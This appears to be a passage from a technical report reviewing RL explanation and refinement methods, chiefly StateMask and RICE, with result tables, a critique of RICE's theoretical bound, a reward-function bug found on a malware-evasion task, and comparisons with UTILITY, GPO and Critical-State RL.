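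RICE's bonus does not solve this problem. PPOMask also had a term that encouraged masking, and such a bonus further rewards the network for masking the agent's mistakes. The similar fidelity on RICE's eight tasks suggests that the problem was not serious for those agents. But it should get worse the more an agent has left to learn, and RICE is designed to improve imperfect agents. StateMask's absolute difference is harder to train with, but it penalises the mask network when masking improves the agent's performance.

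StateMask can also miss important steps, as Cheng and colleagues acknowledge. If an agent makes a brilliant move and a terrible one in the same episode, randomising both may leave the expected reward unchanged, and the mask network may treat both as unimportant. They also note that random actions are too dangerous in many real settings, so the method depends on a good simulator.

### Several agents, and language models

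StateMask explains one agent at a time, even in games with several. In *MAGIC-MASK*, Maliha and Hougen (2025) give every agent its own mask network and let the agents share the states in which they have already acted at random, so that they can concentrate on other states. They tested it in five environments, including highway driving with several cars and a football simulator, and report higher fidelity than earlier methods. But their procedure trains the agents from scratch together with the masks, which is a different task from explaining an agent that is already trained. Because the agents learn while some of their actions are random, they could become less sensitive to such disturbances.

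Xing's group dropped the mask network when it turned to language models. A language model's basic action is to produce one token, which is a word or part of a word. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *GPO* that a single token means little in a chain of reasoning, so they treat each line of reasoning as a step. To score a step, they have the model complete the solution several times from that point and measure how much the share of correct answers rises or falls compared with the step before.

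Suppose 2 in 10 completions are correct after the first line, 6 in 10 after the second and 1 in 10 after the third. The second line scores +0.4 and the third −0.5. GPO picks the second line because it has the highest score, and trains the model on new attempts that continue from the end of that line. These attempts rewrite the third line, where the original went wrong. Yu and colleagues report consistent improvements on seven datasets with five training algorithms.

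This score measures something different from a mask network's. If a Pong agent reliably makes the one move that saves the rally, its chance of winning is the same before and after the move, so a GPO-style score would be zero. A mask network would mark the same step as critical, because a random move there would lose. GPO's measure suits training, because the model has little left to learn from a step it already gets right, but it would miss many of the steps that a successful agent depends on.

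## RICE: restarting training from critical states

Training often stalls before an agent is as good as it could be, and the agent keeps making the same mistakes even with more training. Cheng and colleagues call this a training bottleneck. A common cause is a local optimum, a policy that any small change makes worse even though a very different policy would do better. PPO improves a policy in small steps, so it has trouble reaching the better one. For example, a Pong agent that almost always moves up may win most of its rallies, seldom face a low ball, and try moving down too rarely to learn that it works.

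Retraining an agent from scratch with a different algorithm can be expensive. AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II agent, took more than a month to train, and Cheng and colleagues estimate that retraining an agent of that level can cost millions of dollars. RICE instead keeps the trained agent and changes the states from which it continues training.

### The earlier repair

The group had already tried a simpler version of this in the StateMask paper. Cheng and colleagues replayed recorded episodes up to the start of the most critical stretch and continued training from there to the end of the game. The win rate rose by 2.42 percentage points in You-Shall-Not-Pass, 2.40 in Connect 4, 1.87 in Pong and 0.47 in DouDizhu, the four games in their main table.

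Other explanation methods gave smaller gains, though sometimes only slightly. Training from EDGE's critical steps added 2.00 points in Connect 4, and training from LazyMDP's added 1.47 in Pong. There was no control with randomly chosen steps, so some of the improvement may have come from more training.

In the RICE paper, Cheng and colleagues identify two weaknesses in this repair. An agent that trains only from critical states can overfit to them and get worse at reaching them from a normal start. Changing the starting state also does not by itself make the agent try new actions, so it can remain stuck in the same local optimum.

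### The training loop

RICE addresses the first weakness by mixing starting states and the second by adding an exploration bonus. In each round of training, with probability p, RICE runs the old policy for one episode, uses the mask network to find the most critical state, and resets the simulator to that state. Otherwise, the round begins from a normal starting state. The agent continues from there, and PPO updates its policy. The best values of p were usually 0.25 and 0.5.

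The exploration bonus comes from random network distillation, which uses two neural networks to measure how unfamiliar a state is. The first network, f, has random parameters that never change, so it converts each state into an arbitrary list of numbers. The second, f̂, learns to reproduce those numbers for the states the agent visits. Its errors are small for states like the ones it has practised on and large for unfamiliar ones. RICE adds the squared error to the reward for each step:

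R′ = R + λ‖f(s′) − f̂(s′)‖²

Here s′ is the state the agent has just reached, and λ sets the size of the bonus. A simulated robot almost never reaches exactly the same state twice, so the simpler method of counting visits would not work well. As more states become familiar, the bonus shrinks towards zero and the agent goes back to pursuing the game's own reward.

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that a 2023 method called PPO++ already mixed normal starting states with states drawn at random from a trained policy's episodes. RICE's main addition is to choose critical states instead of random ones, so the most informative comparison is between the two.

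### The theoretical bound

Cheng and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument for choosing critical states. It describes RICE's starting-state distribution as

μ(s) = βd̂(s) + (1 − β)ρ(s)

where ρ is the normal starting-state distribution, d̂ is the distribution of the critical states, and β is the share of episodes that start from critical states. The argument then limits how far the refined policy can fall short of the best possible one:

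V\*(ρ) − V′(ρ) ≤ C · ε/(1 − γ)² · maxₛ [d\*(s)/d̂(s)]

The left side is the difference in expected reward between the best policy and the refined one when both begin from normal starting states. On the right, C is a constant, and ε is an upper bound on how much the refined policy could still gain, on average, by changing a single action. The last factor measures mismatch as the largest ratio, across all states, of the share of time the best policy spends in a state, d\*(s), to that state's share of the critical states. If the best policy spends 10% of its time in a state that makes up 1% of the critical states, the mismatch is at least 10.

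Cheng and colleagues argue that choosing critical states with the mask network is equivalent to drawing states from the episodes of a better policy than the old one. They then assume that a better policy has a smaller mismatch. If both hold, RICE has a smaller bound than random selection.

The proof has several problems, which come from this report's own analysis rather than published objections. The first is that it compares upper bounds rather than actual results, so a method with a smaller upper bound than another can still produce a worse agent.

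The assumption about better policies is also doubtful. Cheng and colleagues check it only in an example with two states, where spending more time in the good state means spending less in the bad one. With more states, it can fail. Suppose an agent chooses between three rooms, worth 10, 5 and 0. One policy picks the room worth 5 99% of the time and the room worth 10 1% of the time, for an average of 5.05. Another picks the room worth 10 10% of the time, the room worth 5 10% and the empty room 80%, for an average of 1.5. The best policy always picks the room worth 10, so the mismatch in that room is 100 for the first policy and 10 for the second. The first policy earns more but has the worse mismatch because it has settled into a local optimum, the situation RICE is meant for.

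There is a further gap in the claim that the mask network's choices amount to a better policy. The proof gives each combination of state and action a weight, w(s, a), with higher weights for better actions. But the mask network sees only the state, so every action in a state gets the same weight, w(s), and the weights cancel out:

π̂(a|s) = d(s)π(a|s)w(s) / [d(s)w(s)] = π(a|s)

The supposedly better policy π̂ is then identical to the old policy π. Cheng and colleagues respond that the mask network takes the action into account implicitly. This is partly true, since the network's score reflects how the agent usually acts in that state, but the score still does not distinguish between the actions the agent could take there.

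The proof doesn't explain why mixing helps either. It drops the normal starts from μ, which leaves a factor of 1/β in the constant C. The bound is therefore lowest when every episode starts from a critical state, but this worked badly in the experiments, so the case for RICE has to rest on the experimental results.

### Results on eight tasks

Four of the eight tasks use simulated robots: Hopper (one leg), Walker2d (two legs), HalfCheetah (a running animal) and Reacher (an arm that moves towards a target). In selfish mining, a cryptocurrency miner earns more by holding back new blocks. The network-defence agent protects computers from an automated attacker and was Cardiff University's winning entry in a competition. In the driving task, a car must drive through traffic to its destination. The last agent alters malware to test whether a detector still recognises it, and its score is the percentage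 of attempts that evade the detector.

The table gives the average final reward in the 2024 paper, with the standard deviation in brackets. Higher is better, including for negative scores.

| Task | Before refining | More PPO training | Critical states only | RICE with random states | RICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3559.44 (19.15) | 3638.75 (16.67) | 3652.06 (8.63) | 3648.98 (39.06) | 3663.91 (20.98) |
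| Walker2d | 3768.79 (18.68) | 3965.63 (9.46) | 3966.96 (3.39) | 3969.64 (6.38) | 3982.79 (3.15) |
| HalfCheetah | 2024.09 (28.34) | 2133.31 (4.11) | 2085.28 (1.92) | 2132.01 (0.76) | 2138.89 (3.22) |
| Reacher | −5.79 (0.73) | −3.04 (0.04) | −3.45 (0.32) | −3.11 (0.42) | −2.66 (0.03) |
| Selfish mining | 14.36 (0.24) | 14.93 (0.45) | 14.53 (0.33) | 15.09 (0.28) | 16.56 (0.63) |
| Network defence | −23.64 (0.27) | −23.58 (0.37) | −26.98 (0.84) | −25.94 (2.34) | −20.02 (0.32) |
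| Driving | 10.30 (2.25) | 13.37 (3.10) | 7.62 (1.77) | 11.72 (1.77) | 17.03 (1.65) |
| Malware | 42.20 (6.86) | 49.33 (8.59) | 50.13 (8.14) | 48.60 (7.60) | 57.53 (8.71) |

RICE has the best average on every task, but the benefit of choosing critical states varies a lot. In Hopper, restarting from critical states scores only 15 points higher than restarting from random ones, less than the standard deviation of either result. Across the four robots, the choice of states accounts for 6% to 14% of RICE's improvement. Ordinary PPO training achieves most of the rest, and in HalfCheetah it does slightly better than RICE with random states. The choice may matter little for these robots because a running robot repeats the same few movements, so one moment is about as useful for practice as another.

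The choice of states matters much more in the other four tasks. It accounts for 79% of the improvement in driving and 67% in selfish mining. In network defence, random states made the agent worse than before, while critical states made it better. The malware result is less certain because RICE's 8.93-point lead over random states is about as large as the standard deviations.

The older repair, which starts only from critical states, made the agent worse in driving and network defence, which supports mixing the starting states. The type of mask network mattered little. In driving, RICE scored 16.28 with StateMask's original network and 17.03 with the simplified one. On the four robots, critical states from AIRS gave results between those from random states and those from the critical states RICE identified.

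Cheng and colleagues also refined a Hopper agent trained with another algorithm, Soft Actor-Critic (SAC). They first trained a PPO network to imitate the agent. RICE then improved it more than the alternatives did, while further SAC training did not improve it. Ordinary PPO training also helped, so part of RICE's improvement came from switching algorithms.

### An early lane change

In one driving episode, the agent's car collided with another car and never reached its destination. The mask network gave the highest importance to a much earlier step, when the agent crossed two lanes into the other car's path. After RICE refined the agent, it took a different route and avoided the collision.

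An explanation that only predicted the result might have highlighted the last moments before the crash, as EDGE did in its losing Pong rally. The lane change is more useful to a developer because the agent could still have avoided the collision then. But this is a single example that Cheng and colleagues chose to present, and the mask network did not identify the better route, which the agent found through further training.

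### Which parts of RICE help

Cheng and colleagues added RICE's components one at a time on the malware task. They trained an agent until it stopped improving, and it succeeded in 33.8% of 500 test runs. More PPO training raised the success rate to 38.8%.

An agent trained only from critical states succeeded in 36.2% of normal test runs, but in 50.8% when the tests also began from critical states. It had learned how to act in those states, but this hardly helped it from a normal start. It had mostly switched from relying on one action to relying on another. When training mixed normal and critical starts, the agent used both actions often and succeeded in 58.4% of runs. Adding the exploration bonus raised this to 68.2%, and a third action became the most common.

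The last two gains are too large to be chance variation between test runs. But results also vary between training runs, and this agent improved by 34.4 points, more than twice the main table's average of 15.3. The ablation also didn't test random states, so it shows that mixed starts help but not how much of the benefit comes from choosing critical ones.

### A fault in the reward function

On the same task, Cheng and colleagues made a discovery that helped the agent more than RICE's training did. They noticed that the agent sometimes repeated one action several times in a row and received a similar reward each time, although the mask network rated only the first as important. If the repeats didn't affect the result, there was no clear reason to reward them.

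The cause was in the reward function. The detector gives each file a score for how suspicious it looks, and the environment rewarded the agent for the difference between the original file's score and the current one. Suppose the first action lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.6 and the next two do nothing. The agent earns 0.3 for each of the three steps, even though only the first lowered the score. A reward based on the change since the previous step would be 0.3, 0 and 0.

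Cheng and colleagues made this correction and tripled the intermediate rewards, many of which were too close to zero for PPO to learn much from. A new agent trained with the corrected reward succeeded in 72.0% of runs, compared with 42.2% for agents trained with the old one. The 42.2% is the average from the main table, measured separately from the 33.8% in the ablation. They don't report the effect of each change separately.

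Correcting the reward therefore added about 30 points, while refining the agent under the faulty reward added about 15. A developer whose agent has stalled should check the reward before repairing the agent, because if the reward is wrong, further training will make the agent better at pursuing the wrong goal. The explanation pointed to a contradiction, but people still had to notice it and trace it to the reward function.

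### When RICE cannot help

RICE needs a simulator that it can reset to any chosen state. In the real world, repeating the same actions may not lead back to the same state. Cheng and colleagues suggest training an agent to reach the critical state through a series of intermediate goals, but this would add another difficult learning problem.

The old policy must also at least occasionally reach the states that matter, because RICE can only pick restart points from that policy's episodes. Cheng and colleagues demonstrate this with Mountain Car, where a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. After a million training steps, their agent was still stuck near the start. All its possible restart points were there too, so RICE did no better than the exploration bonus alone.

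A third limit is that the agent may have nothing left to learn from a critical state, as when a Pong agent already makes the one move that saves a rally. Cheng and colleagues suggest filtering out such states, for instance by checking whether the agent's policy in them has stopped changing.

Liu and Zhu (2025), in *UTILITY*, make this distinction central to a rival method. They look for actions that are worse than the best one available, using the gap

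l(s, a) = maxₐ′ Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a)

The gap is zero for the move that saves the rally and positive for a mistake. UTILITY trains the agent to avoid actions with large gaps. It also infers from behaviour what reward the agent seems to pursue, and uses the difference between this and the real reward to adjust the reward during training.

Liu and Zhu compared UTILITY with RICE and two other methods on four simulated robots, with rewards either at every step or once every 20 steps. RICE improved the original agent in all eight tests but came last of the four methods in seven. With delayed rewards, RICE raised HalfCheetah's score from 383 to 456, while UTILITY raised it to 716. With rewards at every step, RICE raised the score by only 15 points, from 686 to 701, while UTILITY raised it by 138.

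Liu and Zhu's comparison is the most direct outside test of RICE, but they developed a competing method and tested only simulated robots, where choosing critical states had helped least in the original experiments. Their agents also used SAC instead of PPO. Self-imitation learning, which has the agent repeat its past successes, did better than RICE in seven of their eight tests but worse on all four robots in the RICE paper, so the ranking depends on the setup.

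Liu and Zhu also trained agents to avoid the states that RICE identified as critical. These agents did worse than the original agent in seven of the eight tests, which suggests that the agent needed to visit many of those states to succeed. The experiment did not test RICE's own training, which sends the agent to critical states to practise.

Language models that use software tools raise the same problem. *Critical-State RL* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to check whether a model has something to learn at a particular step before training it there. The model produces several responses to the same situation, then continues from each one several times. If the average result differs between responses, the model can learn to prefer the better ones. If results vary just as much between continuations of the same response, the variation comes from what happens later, and training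 at this step will achieve little.

Chen and colleagues tested this on tasks where a tool the model needs is missing at first and becomes available one turn later. The check selected the response after the tool appears. Training that response raised the success rate of Gemma, a Google model, from 14% to 28.3%, while training the response before the tool appears lowered it to 9.5%. In tasks where the user initially leaves out a necessary detail, the check selected the earlier response, and training it produced a smaller gain, from 43.5% to 47.3%. The researchers repeated the training four times for the selected responses but only once for the alternatives, so the size of the drop to 9.5% is uncertain.
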